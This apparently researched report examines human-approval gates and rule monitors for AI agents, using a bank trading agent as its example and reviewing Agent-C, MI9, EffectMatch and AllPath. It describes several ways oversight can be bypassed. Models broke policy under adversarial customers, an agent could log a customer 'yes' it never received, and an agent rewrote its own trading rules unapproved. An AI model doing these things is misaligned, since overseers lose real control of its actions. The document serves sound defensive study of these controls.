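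Faramesh recognises duplicate calls by their hash. If a client wants 500 ACME shares in the morning and another 500 in the afternoon, the two calls may be identical, and the gate would then treat the second as a repeat. Including the order number in each call prevents this. The bank's system should assign the number, because an agent that missed a confirmation might otherwise submit the same purchase again under a new number.

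### How current toolkits hold a call

Developers can get the pause itself from existing software. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains how to mark a tool with `needsApproval: true`. When the model calls that tool, the toolkit stops the run and returns a list of pending calls and the state of the run. The developer's application approves or rejects each call and continues the same run from that state. If the desk head is away, the application can save the state and load it again hours later. The pause also works for calls from an agent that another agent started.

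The toolkit makes the run wait for a decision, but doesn't ensure that a person makes it. OpenAI's sample program approves every pending call automatically in a loop. The loop is a placeholder, but if a developer copied it unchanged, the run would pause and then continue without anyone reviewing the call. The application has to establish who may approve, check that person's identity and decide what happens if nobody responds. It also has to protect the saved state, because someone who could edit it might be able to change an order after the desk head had approved it.

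For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to compare the target, arguments, caller and time of each sensitive action with what the client has authorised, and to refuse the action if the review times out. OpenAI's general input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and its output checks only for the last, so it recommends putting checks next to the tool that causes the effect, which is where the bank has its gate.

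Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes several methods, two of which suit the share agent. In the first, the developer writes the task as a workflow, a fixed series of steps, and adds a step called `waitForApproval()`. The workflow can wait for months without keeping the agent running. The developer can set a time limit and schedule follow-ups, such as a reminder after 4 hours and a message to a manager after 24.

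The developer's code determines what happens after the time limit. One of Cloudflare's samples treats an empty result as an expired wait and stops with an error. A simpler sample processes an expense claim without checking whether the result is empty. If an expired wait also returns an empty result there, the claim would go through without approval. That case is worth testing before connecting any code based on the sample to real money.

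Cloudflare's other method, Code Mode, is for agents that write short programs to call their tools. When a program reaches a call that needs approval, the software stores the tool's name and arguments and stops before making the call. After approval, it runs the same program again from the beginning. It uses stored results for calls that had already finished, so it doesn't resend an email it sent before the pause. But if approval takes hours, the program may use an outdated result, such as a share price from that morning. The developer has to check anything that may have changed during the wait, as Faramesh does by evaluating the call again.

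| | What the software stores | What happens after approval | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's toolkit | The pending calls and the state of the run, which the application can save | The same run continues | The approver's identity, time limits, protection of the saved state, checks for changes |
| Cloudflare's workflows | The progress of the workflow | The next step runs | The approver's identity, handling of expired waits, checks for changes |
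| Cloudflare's Code Mode | The tool, its arguments and the results of earlier calls | The program runs again with the stored results | The approver's identity, checks for outdated results |

Cloudflare's samples also leave dual control to the developer. A sample web page sends the word "admin" as the approver's name, and the program stores whatever name it receives, so a real application has to take the name from the user's login. Another sample, for actions that need several approvals, stops the same user from approving twice but doesn't check whether one of the approvers also made the request.

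### What an approval has to name

Once the desk head has made a decision, the bank stores it in an *approval record*, which states who approved which exact action, when, and until when the approval is valid. If the record says only "order 17: approved", the agent may be able to use it for a trade that the desk head never considered:

| Missing from the record | What the desk head approved | What could go out instead |
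|---|---|---|
| Amount | 500 shares | 5,000 shares, after the agent amends order 17 |
| Recipient | A purchase for client A's account | The same purchase for client B's account |
| Account state | A $25,000 purchase while the client has $40,000 in cash | The same purchase after the client has withdrawn $30,000 |
| Expiry | A purchase on Monday morning | The same purchase on Tuesday, after ACME has warned of a loss |

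Storing the arguments when the call is held deals with the first two rows. The software described by Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, does this by saving a snapshot of the request's parameters before it asks for approval. But a snapshot of the request can't reveal that the client has since withdrawn the money. A fuller record for order 17 might look like this:

```
order          17
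action         buy 500 ACME at no more than $51 each
account        client A
requested by   Ana
approved by    desk head, 10:04
valid until    11:04
conditions     at least $25,500 in cash; no trading halt in ACME
uses           1
signature      (computed from everything above)
```

When the agent calls `execute_order`, the gate compares the call with the record, checks the time and the conditions, and confirms that the approval is unused. If any check fails, the order needs a new approval.

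The conditions are the hardest part to choose. If the record included the exact state of the account, even a $3 dividend would invalidate the approval, and the desk head would have to keep reapproving the same orders. If it included nothing about the account, the purchase could overdraw the account. The record should contain only the facts that could change the desk head's decision, such as the cash available and the highest acceptable price.

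### The European rule for online payments

Banks in the EU already do much of this for their customers' online payments. Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, which has applied since September 2019, covers the authentication code that a bank's software generates when a customer confirms a payment, for example with a fingerprint in a banking app. The bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and the bank may accept it only for that payment's amount and payee. Any change to either invalidates the code. Under Article 4, the bank may accept each code only once.

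Suppose a customer confirms a payment of €250 to a furniture shop. If malicious software then changes the payee's account number, the code no longer matches, and the bank must refuse the payment. The same protection would apply if an AI agent made the change. The bank doesn't need to find out who altered the payment or why, because it checks the code against the payment it receives.

The regulation also covers two cases that resemble problems with share orders. With some card payments, such as a hotel deposit, nobody knows the final amount in advance, so the customer agrees to a maximum that the bank may block on the account, and the code is specific to that amount. The desk head can similarly approve a maximum price. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees. This is a useful model for approving several orders together, since the agent can't add another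 order later.

The rule has exemptions, including one for many remote payments of up to €30, and it doesn't apply to share orders. It also doesn't tie the code to the state of the account, which the bank checks separately. But banks across the EU bind approvals to an amount and a recipient every day, which is good evidence that doing so is practical.

### EffectMatch, step by step

An agent can stay within an approved call and still cause a change that nobody approved. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, an agent has to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The database has a *trigger*, a small program that runs automatically when a record changes, and this trigger also creates a notification. The call is correct and the database reports success, but the result includes an extra change. EffectMatch therefore requires approval of the result as well as the call.

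Before the agent's command runs, the business application records every lasting change the command is allowed to make. For the invoice, this *approved result* has one item, the change of status from "pending" to "paid". In another example, a customer who ordered a phone and a phone case wants to cancel whatever hasn't shipped. The phone has already arrived, so the approved result cancels only the case and refunds exactly 35 in the task's currency by the original payment method. Approval to "cancel the order" would not specify which item to cancel, how much to refund or by what method.

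EffectMatch puts the approved result into a signed licence for a single execution. The licence also records the source of the approval, the state of the task, the version of the plan and an expiry time. Before anything runs, the software checks whether these details still apply. For example, if someone has blocklisted a supplier since the approval of a payment to it, the state has changed and EffectMatch rejects the payment. This is stricter than Faramesh's second evaluation, which could still permit an action after a harmless change.

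If the licence is still valid, the software *claims* it, which means marking it as used. The claim comes before the action because the program might crash between the two:

```
Act first, then claim:   crash in between  →  the payment went out, and the licence

still allows another one
Claim first, then act:   crash in between  →  no payment went out, and somebody

has to approve it again
```

The second outcome is annoying, but the first can cost the bank money. Claiming a licence is also a single indivisible step, so two copies of the program can't both claim the same one.

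Next, EffectMatch runs the command inside a database transaction, a group of changes that the database can still undo. It records all the changes, including those made by triggers, and compares them with the approved result. For the invoice, the comparison looks like this:

```
Approved:   invoice 4711: pending → paid
Observed:   invoice 4711: pending → paid
            new notification for invoice 4711
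```

The two lists differ, so EffectMatch undoes both changes. If the lists had matched, it would have issued a second single-use permit for this exact result, checked everything once more and saved the changes. It also stores its decision permanently, and later steps, such as closing the month's accounts, have to read that decision before they start.

### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues took twelve public test tasks from shopping, customer service and travel, and worked out the approved results before running them. They then introduced faults, such as a missing change, a repeated call, a wrong value or an extra change. The table counts only the faulty runs that ended in a wrong result:

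| | Correct results saved | Wrong results saved |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 36 of 36 | 117 of 117 |
| Undo everything if a tool reports an error | 36 of 36 | 117 of 117 |
| EffectMatch | 36 of 36 | 0 of 117 |

The middle method failed because none of these faults made a tool report an error. In another 27 runs, the agent repeated a call but the result was still correct. EffectMatch kept all 27, while the middle method discarded 12.

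On three database tasks, the researchers compared EffectMatch with a rule that examined only the agent's commands. The rule blocked all nine commands with a visible unapproved change. When triggers caused the fault instead, the commands looked normal, and the rule let through all 27 wrong results, while EffectMatch stopped them all. A gate that checks only calls, like the bank's order machine, would also miss faults caused by triggers.

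The researchers also removed parts of EffectMatch one at a time. Without the single-use limit, a replayed approval caused a second external action in all 20 runs. In another 45 runs, the result was correct but the approval belonged to a different execution. The full system rejected all 45, while the version that didn't check which execution an approval belonged to accepted them all. These results show that each part does something the other parts don't, but the tests don't measure how often such faults occur in ordinary use, because the researchers created the faults on purpose.

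A larger test with 206 tasks also ended without a wrong result, and EffectMatch saved all 618 correct ones. The approved results came from an earlier correct run of each task, so EffectMatch had the right answer to compare with. That is a fair test of the comparison, but a real bank has to write the approved result before it has seen a correct run. This is fairly easy for a cancelled order, but the desk head would probably have to turn a request like "make this portfolio less risky" into specific orders first.

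The researchers also ran language models on six of the tasks, using three agent setups. With EffectMatch, 51 of 54 runs saved the correct result. The other three produced the right changes, but the surrounding software didn't trigger the final check when the model finished. All three succeeded when rerun after the researchers fixed this. In a separate timing test, EffectMatch added about one millisecond to a typical task, not counting the model's running time.

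EffectMatch's strictness held up correct work when programs crashed. In 90 runs, the researchers stopped the program after it had saved a correct result but before it had stored its decision. EffectMatch blocked the next step in all 90 because, without a stored decision, it couldn't treat the task as complete. Someone would have had to look into each case, which for payments seems better than guessing whether the task was complete.

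For the share agent, the biggest limitation is that a stock exchange can't undo a trade the way a database undoes a transaction. For such outside systems, EffectMatch can write the request itself from the approved result, so the agent can't add or change a field. It then reads back what happened. If the reply is lost, it records the outcome as uncertain and doesn't resend the request. In a test with GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, EffectMatch detected all 40 changed titles and blocked the next step each time, but the changed titles stayed in place. If the exchange filled order 17 incorrectly, EffectMatch could likewise keep the agent from acting on the mistake, but the client would already own the shares.

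## How well have such rules worked in tests and in use?

Tests show that a gate can make an agent follow written rules, usually without reducing the number of tasks it completes. Evidence on human approval is much more limited. The MI9 paper reports no separate test of its finite-state engine. In Agent-C's tests, the agent itself recorded the confirmations, and a trading agent in daily use sent only twelve orders through its approval queue.

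### The finite-state engine in MI9

The finite-state engine is one of six parts of MI9, the framework that researchers from Barclays and Columbia University published in 2025. Another part scores each agent from 0 to 3 on twelve abilities, such as planning several steps ahead or remembering earlier sessions. The total, divided by 36, determines how closely MI9 monitors the agent. The remaining parts record events, adjust permissions, look for unusual behaviour and restrict agents that break rules.

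Wang and colleagues compile each rule into a finite-state machine and run a separate copy for each agent, which leaves gaps when several agents share a task. A transition can depend on the event type, the agent's risk tier or any other recorded detail, and a rule can set a time limit. Most rules cover fewer than ten events, partly so that people can audit them. The work per event grows in proportion to the number of active rules, so the engine should be fast.

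In their dual-control example, where an agent tries to trade without an independent approval, the engine blocks the trade until a person authorises it. A second example concerns bank transfers:

```
idle              –transfer→                          pending approval
pending approval  –manager's approval within 60 s→    accepted
pending approval  –60 s without approval→             violation
```

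Wang and colleagues don't specify whether the transfer is held during those 60 seconds. If it is, the rule is "approve before execute" with a deadline, and a gate can enforce it. If the transfer goes out immediately, the engine can only report a missing approval. The trading example suggests that they intend the transfer to be held. But another of their rules requires an approval *after* a database change, and a gate cannot enforce that by checking the change when it arrives.

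The transfer rule also accepts approval from "an agent with a manager-role". This may be loose wording for a human manager, but taken literally, it would let one piece of software approve another's transfer. A bank that wanted dual control would have to specify that the approver is a person.

### Who produced MI9's results?

Wang and colleagues evaluated MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, 366 of them from finance and banking. They compared it with Open Policy Agent, a general program for checking rules, paired with either OpenTelemetry or LangSmith, which record what software does.

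| | MI9 | OpenTelemetry and Open Policy Agent | LangSmith and Open Policy Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.81% | 93.98% | 68.52% |
| Types of violation detected | 94.41% | 84.44% | 60.46% |
| Violations with an earlier warning | 0.672 | 0.341 | 0.107 |
| Attempts blocked while the agent ran | 0.578 | 0.116 | 0.020 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote the scenarios behind these figures. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the governance logs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored those logs using written rules. Wang and colleagues describe no step in which the finite-state engine read a trace, and their appendix calls MI9 a "theoretical" framework. The 99.81 per cent therefore seems to measure how often a language model wrote a log in which MI9 detected the violation. Wang and colleagues stress that MI9's detection logic needs no language model when deployed. This is true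 of the design, but the evaluation did not test that logic.

The figures also cover all six parts together, so even if they are accurate, they don't show how much the engine's finite-state rules contributed. The scenarios were not mainly about approvals either. There was no attack in 362 of them, and the most common attacks in the others were prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads, and model inversion, where an attacker tries to recover a model's training data. Some scenarios may include a skipped approval, but the published categories don't list these separately.

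The comparison favoured MI9 from the start because the two rival systems had no record of the agent's goals and reasoning, where Wang and colleagues believe most violations begin. Such records are arguably useful, but a system that receives them will detect more of the violations that only they reveal.

For an approval rule, the blocking figure matters more than the detection figure. A value of 0.578 means that about 58 per cent of attempted violations were blocked. If the bank's gate detected every unapproved trade but stopped only 58 in 100, the client would still own the shares from the other 42. Part of the gap between detection and blocking may be deliberate, because MI9 responds to violations in stages. It may add monitoring, stop the agent from making new plans, take away tools or move the agent into a simulation. Wang and colleagues worry that stopping a trading agent abruptly could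 leave the bank with half of a paired trade. That is a good reason not to switch off the whole agent, but refusing one unapproved order doesn't have this drawback.

### An approval whose message arrives late

Events on a computer network can arrive out of order, so MI9 holds them for a short time, called a reordering window, and sorts them before passing them to the engine. It processes events that miss the window as they arrive. Wang and colleagues claim that late events can make the engine miss violations but never cause false alarms.

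Their own transfer rule is a counterexample. Suppose the reordering window is ten seconds and the manager approves in time, but the network delays the message:

```
Time        What happens                  What the engine receives
10:00:00    The agent requests transfer   The request
10:00:40    The manager approves          –
10:01:00    –                             60 seconds have passed
10:01:10    –                             The reordering window closes → violation
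10:01:15    –                             The approval from 10:00:40
```

The manager followed the rule, but the engine still reported a violation. A longer window would help with this message, but another could arrive even later. The problem arises whenever the *absence* of an event counts as a violation, because the engine can't distinguish an approval that never happened from one whose message hasn't arrived yet.

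Rules about order can also produce false alarms when records of events arrive out of order. For example, a rule might forbid an agent to send messages after it has opened a confidential file. An agent that sends a message and then opens the file has followed the rule, but if the record of the message arrives last, the engine receives the events in the forbidden order.

Wang and colleagues made the claim because they consider it worse to halt legitimate work by mistake than to miss an occasional violation. For an irreversible trade, the bank would usually rather halt a legitimate order than miss a violation. If the gate holds order 17 until the approval arrives, a message delayed by 35 seconds delays the order by 35 seconds, and nobody has to investigate an alarm. The bank still has to decide whether its deadline applies to the time when the manager approved or the time when the approval reached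 the gate. Using the time of approval is fairer to the manager, but then the gate has to wait some time past the deadline for delayed messages before it can close an order.

### How Agent-C checks a call

Agent-C is the checker that Kamath and colleagues published in December 2025. Unlike MI9's engine, it ran in its own tests. Its rule language has three main words for the order of calls, which would look like this for the share agent:

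```
Before:  for every execute_order at time t,
         there is an approval at some time t′ < t

After:   for every execute_order at time t,
         there is a confirmation at some time t′ > t

Seq:     there is a research_share at some time t
         and an execute_order at some time t′ > t
```

An agent that does nothing satisfies `Before` and `After` because it makes no trade that needs an approval or a confirmation. It breaks `Seq`, which requires both calls to happen. Each rule can also compare arguments to require that the approval be for the same order as the trade.

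Like the formula ρ for the bank's rule, `Before` lets the agent use one approval for several trades. A negated `Seq` rule prevents this by forbidding any trace in which `execute_order` appears more than once for order 17.

Rules can also refer to *tool state*, the data that tools hold, such as an order's status or original payment method. Each tool's developers supply small functions that read this data without changing it. Agent-C runs the functions a rule needs just before it checks a call. This works as long as no other program changes the data in the meantime, which Kamath and colleagues assume.

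Agent-C does not compile its rules into a finite-state machine. It translates them and the trace into logical formulas and gives these to Z3, a *solver*, which is a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together. A call then goes through these steps:

1. The model proposes a call.
2. Agent-C reads the tool state that the rules refer to.
3. The solver checks whether the trace, with this call added, could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule.
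4. If it could, the call runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again.

When a model's internals are available, Agent-C can go back to the tool name and regenerate the call without restarting the whole output. Commercial models don't allow this, so Agent-C has to resend the full prompt. After several failed attempts, it adds an error message to the model's input. The solver has two minutes for each check, and a call runs only after a positive answer, so a check that times out blocks the call.

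Under an `After` rule that requires a confirmation after a trade, the solver allows the trade because the agent may still send the confirmation. If the agent tries to finish without sending it, Agent-C ends the run with an error. Like other monitors that can only refuse or halt, Agent-C can't make the agent send the confirmation.

### The retail and airline tests

Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, a public set of customer service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. They added 34 adversarial cases, 17 in each setting, in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. In one, a traveller asks the agent to cancel someone else's reservation. In another, a customer who has already received an order insists it is still pending and demands a cancellation.

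With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, followed the rules in every run and none of the attacks succeeded. The table shows how they did without it, and how many ordinary tasks they completed in each condition:

| | Ordinary runs that followed the rules, without Agent-C | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with Agent-C | Adversarial runs that followed the rules, without Agent-C | Adversarial runs that ended in harm, without Agent-C |
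|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 47.1% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 70.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% → 42.8% | 78.4% | 2.0% |

Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 13 of the shop's 17 adversarial cases, but the customer achieved the harmful goal in only 5. Many violations fall short of the full harm, such as when the agent looks up a stranger's order but doesn't cancel it.

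The figures for completed tasks count only runs that also followed the rules, so an unrestricted agent that gives the customer the right refund but skips a required check gets no credit. Agent-C's advantage comes partly from this definition. Some of the gains are also small, and the one for Sonnet 4.5 on airline tasks is about as large as the reported uncertainty. The results are still encouraging because the gate refused calls without leaving more tasks unfinished. Refusals often seem to have led the model to do the missing step. But even with Agent-C enforcing the rules, both models failed more than half of the airline tasks.

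The comparison with other safeguards used only Qwen3, a family of smaller open models. AgentSpec is another language for writing rules about an agent's tool calls, which ordinary code then checks. DynaGuard is a language model that reads a policy in plain English and judges whether the agent is following it. These are the results for the largest Qwen3 model in the test, on ordinary tasks:

| | Shop: followed the rules | Shop: completed tasks | Airline: followed the rules | Airline: completed tasks |
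|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

DynaGuard made the agent follow the rules more often, but in the shop tests it also cut the number of completed tasks by more than half. In one conversation described by Kamath and colleagues, it rejected many calls and still let the agent read an order before identifying the customer. In the shop's adversarial cases, 10 of 51 runs ended in harm with DynaGuard, compared with 7 of 51 without any safeguard. The difference is too small to show that DynaGuard increased harm, but there is no sign in these runs that it reduced harm.

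AgentSpec did much better, and it completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C. It still fell short of 100 per cent, although ordinary code also checks its rules. Kamath and colleagues explain that these rules can't refer to tool state, and that AgentSpec failed to enforce the limits on cancelling flights. They also wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's own developers might have written better ones, so the gap reflects both the language and how well this team used it.

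With the largest Qwen3 model, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C, compared with 333 seconds without a safeguard. The extra time is acceptable if a person has to approve the action anyway, but it might annoy a customer who wants a quick answer.

### Why the score had to be 100 per cent

The perfect scores follow from how Agent-C works. It adds a call only if the solver finds that the longer trace can still satisfy every rule, and it ends a run normally only if the finished trace does satisfy them. Kamath and colleagues prove by induction on the calls that every run that ends normally complies. A lower score would have meant a bug in the program or an error in the proof. The tests are therefore useful evidence that the program works, but they add little evidence for the idea behind it.

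*VerAct* (Nguyen) reports zero violations in 28,080 episodes with a system in which a language model proposes actions and separate code checks them. Performance fell by 41 per cent when language models checked their own actions, mostly because they confused the order of events or got the arithmetic wrong. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses one set of temporal rules to measure, enforce and train compliance. The score is reproducible because no language model has to judge the record of the agent's actions, but a perfect score is to be expected when the same rules both block calls and grade the result.

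Such a score doesn't measure whether the rules are right. If the bank forgot to require matching order numbers, the agent could use one order's approval for another and still score 100 per cent.

Kamath and colleagues' own material seems to contain a mistake of this sort. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write rules from the shop's English policy and printed one, about reading customer profiles, next to a handwritten version. The handwritten rule lets the agent read a profile only if it has identified the customer the profile belongs to. The model's rule, as printed, lets the agent read any profile once it has found some customer by email. Unless another rule prevents it, a customer could read a stranger's details.

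Kamath and colleagues call both versions correct. When they gave the full set of model-written rules to a small Qwen3 model, it scored 100 per cent for compliance and completed 42.11 per cent of the shop's ordinary tasks, the same results as with the handwritten rules. They take this as a sign that people who can't write formal rules could have a language model write them. But ordinary customers have no reason to ask for a stranger's profile, so these tasks couldn't reveal the difference between the two versions. A better test would run the adversarial cases with the model-written rules, or have a program search for traces that one version allows and the other forbids.

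### The agent records the customer's confirmation

The shop's policy requires the agent to describe any important change, such as a cancellation or return, and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before making it. Agent-C needs an event for this "yes", so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`. The agent calls it to record the customer's approval in the trace, and it has no other effect.

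The agent can therefore satisfy the confirmation rule without asking anyone:

```
action_confirmed("cancel_pending_order", order 17)    the agent calls this
cancel_pending_order(order 17)                        the solver permits this
```

The solver checks that the first call came before the second and named the same action and order, but not whether the customer agreed. Kamath and colleagues don't report how often an agent recorded a confirmation it had not received. The number could be zero, but their 100 per cent result would be the same if it were high.

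None of the 34 adversarial cases targets this weakness. They test whether a customer can talk the agent into a forbidden action, and rules about ownership, order status and payment methods are enough for those cases. A test of the confirmation rule would compare each `action_confirmed` call with the conversation before it.

The record is also less specific than the approval the bank needs. In the printed example, it contains the action's name and an order number. For a return, such a record would leave out which items the customer is sending back and where the refund should go. The agent could describe a refund to a credit card, get a "yes", and then send the money to a gift card, which the policy also allows.

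Even an accurate record would show only that the customer confirmed her own request. This protects her from an agent that misunderstood her, but it isn't dual control. The tests of Agent-C are good evidence that a gate can enforce an order of events, but they don't establish whether anyone approved anything. The bank can use the same solver and rules if its approval system, rather than the agent, records the approval.

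### AllPath, a trading agent in daily use

*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a system much closer to the share agent. AllPath is a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026 on a paper-trading account, which uses live market prices but no real money. Zhang is its only operator. A second account mirrors his real holdings, but AllPath never sends orders from it, so he places any approved trade by hand.

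Each investment has a strategy file with its reasons, its trading rules and a permission level. A typical rule is "sell everything if the price falls below $170". Ordinary code compares the rules with market prices every 15 to 60 minutes, without a language model. What happens when a condition is met depends on the permission level:

| Permission | What happens |
|---|---|
| Notify | The operator receives a message |
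| Confirm | The order waits until the operator approves or rejects it |
| Automatic, for rules marked as mechanical | The order goes out at once if it is within the risk limits |

The operator can also discuss the market with a language model, which can propose an order but can't place or approve one. All orders, including those he has approved, have to pass the same limits on value and number of trades. He can approve an order on a web page or through a link in a notification. The link expires after 24 hours or one use, even if the order fails.

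The approval page shows what has changed since the rule fired. In one demonstration, a rule triggers a request to buy $2,000 of shares in the chip maker AMD because the price has dropped to $154.62. By the time the operator opens the page, the price has risen 6.2 per cent to $164.15, and he can see that the reason for the purchase has gone. AllPath doesn't express this process in temporal logic, but the process works much like the bank's order machine. Many trading rules also have two states of their own, "armed" and "fired", and only the operator can re-arm a rule that has fired.

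The published records cover about seven and a half weeks, ending on 2 October, and include only twelve stock orders that went through the approval queue. The operator approved eleven and rejected one. All other orders came from automatic rules and went through only the checks in code. Zhang and Li don't report how many there were or how they turned out, so readers can't compare approved orders with automatic ones.

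They report no order that escaped the queue, but twelve orders are too few to establish much. If each order had a one-in-ten chance of escaping, there would still be a 28 per cent chance of seeing none escape in twelve (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). They don't report profits or losses, because a few weeks would be too short to judge strategies meant to run for months.

Waiting for approval led to trades at worse prices. In its notes, the agent recorded delays of about 20 to 120 minutes on shares whose prices move quickly. A rule to sell Micron shares above $1,050 led to a sale at $1,038, about 1.1 per cent worse than the trigger price. A rule to buy below $1,030 led to a purchase at $1,034, about 0.4 per cent worse, though this purchase came after the published records end. The agent concluded that it should treat each trigger as a range of about one per cent either way. That seems sensible for an investment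 over months, but the range is too wide for an agent that trades for tiny short-term gains.

### When the agent rewrites its own trading rules

AllPath offers more evidence on changes to strategies than on orders. Every night, a language model reviews the day and can propose new trading rules. For the first two and a half weeks, these changes needed the operator's approval. From the evening of 27 August, AllPath applied them automatically, but changes from his conversations with the agent still needed his approval.

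| Period in 2026 | Source of the change | Who or what decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–27 August | Nightly review | The operator, after checks in code | 4 approved, 2 rejected |
| 27 August – 2 October | Nightly review | Checks in code alone | 56 applied |
| 27 August – 2 October | Conversation with the operator | The operator, after checks in code | 53 approved, 1 rejected, 3 replaced by newer drafts |

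The code checked that nobody had changed the file since the agent wrote its proposal, that the version number went up, and that the proposal changed only the reasons and trading rules. The agent therefore couldn't raise its own permission from "confirm" to "automatic". These checks rejected none of the agent's proposals, which is unsurprising because they don't assess whether a trade is a good idea.

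The operator did assess that in both of his early rejections, when he turned down proposals to buy closer to the current price after chip shares had risen. The agent had given a coherent argument, but he believed the industry moves in cycles and wanted to wait for lower prices. He wrote down this explanation only in September, after both decisions, and nobody knows whether he was right about the market. His six decisions in this period took a median of 8.8 hours, and one took more than three days because of a weekend.

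Once the agent could change its strategies without approval, it added 19 new rules. The operator later removed 11 of them, after they had been active for a median of eight days. Zhang and Li conclude that oversight happened later instead of disappearing. Four of the removals undid one idea that the agent had added to four strategies on the same night, so the 11 were not all separate judgements. The operator may also have removed some rules for reasons unrelated to their quality.

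If a strategy has automatic permission, the agent can rewrite a condition at night and the new condition can trigger a trade the next day, without anyone having approved the change or the trade. With "confirm" permission, the operator still sees the order. A bank or other firm that approves a trading plan instead of each order should therefore also require approval for changes to the plan.

### Failures that no check on a call would catch

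Zhang and Li list 20 faults and incidents, 13 of which were found in reviews before the code went live. An independent reviewer, told to attack the system, found that two processes could execute the same order at the same time. The same kind of review showed that an outdated proposal could cancel a tighter stop-loss, a rule that sells when the price falls too far. Both problems can occur even when an approval rule is correct as written.

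Six incidents occurred in live use. In one, the broker's system reported that a request had succeeded but sent no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted and marked five rules as fired, although no trades existed. If this happened to the share agent, its machine would be in the "executed" state while the client owned no shares. The operator discovered the problem by reading the trading journal, and AllPath now treats a reply without an order number as an error.

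In another incident, all four of his live strategies had the status "draft" for days. AllPath doesn't monitor drafts, so none of their stop-losses could fire, but every page displayed the strategies as usual. The gate couldn't catch this fault because it acts only when a call arrives, and none did. This kind of fault can cost as much as an unapproved trade if the price collapses. AllPath now displays a warning next to any strategy it isn't monitoring.

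A third problem was that a page labeled the time the operator's order went to the broker as the time of the trade, so he misunderstood the state of his account for 17 hours. He might have approved or rejected other orders on that basis. A gate would have let through any he approved, since the approvals would have been genuine.

All of this evidence comes from one system with one operator, who made the decisions and is also an author of the paper about them. He had no money at stake, which might have made him more careless or more relaxed than a desk head at a bank. The market also changed between the two periods. Zhang and Li don't claim that either way of handling changes is safer, and the data wouldn't support that claim. The three incidents above are more valuable, because none of them would have happened in a simulation with a perfect broker and no web pages.

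### Results that depend on older models

All the main models in these studies now have successors, but some results depend on the model much more than others. Agent-C's guarantee does not depend on the model, because the solver applies the same rules whichever model proposes a call. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and the rates at which they broke rules without Agent-C may not hold for newer models, which may resist the 34 adversarial cases better or complete more airline tasks. The comparison with AgentSpec and DynaGuard is even harder to apply to newer models, because it used only small Qwen3 models.

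Gemini 2.5 models wrote the scenarios and logs used to evaluate MI9 and calculated its scores. Repeating the exercise with newer models might give different numbers, but it would still not test the finite-state engine. Testing the engine would require running it on recorded traces in which people had marked the missing approvals.

AllPath used more recent models, Claude Opus 5 for the nightly reviews and Claude Sonnet 5 for conversations. A newer model might have proposed better trading rules, and the operator might then have removed fewer of them. But the broker's system would still have left out the order numbers.

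## Do the people who approve catch the bad actions?

Approvers miss many bad actions. In three experiments published in 2026, people decided on each request in a mix of good and bad actions. They caught between 14 and 76 per cent of the bad ones, depending on the study and on what the approval screen displayed. A gate can prove that the desk head approved order 17, but the approval record looks the same whether she studied the order for five minutes or clicked "approve" while talking on the phone.

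### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approve almost every permission request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share at 93 per cent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97 per cent. Anthropic suspects that many people approve by reflex.

The acceptance rate doesn't show whether people catch the bad actions, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose 1 per cent of requests are bad. Someone who rejects 3 per cent of requests at random catches only 3 per cent of the bad ones, but can have the same 97 per cent acceptance rate as someone who rejects every bad request and a few good ones. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans they are asked to approve, which is more informative because it suggests they read some of what they receive. But a programmer may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather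 than dangerous.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission prompts switched off, according to Anthropic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some users had chosen it to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. If the desk head gets tired, she can't switch off the bank's gate, so she will probably approve faster.

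### Experiments with planted bad actions

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous command at random, so part of the drop may come from hasty testers getting through more requests.

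The 13.6 per cent figure may be too low for a bank. The testers had no code or money of their own at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support making "auto mode", in which a language model checks actions instead of the user, the default for many customers. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

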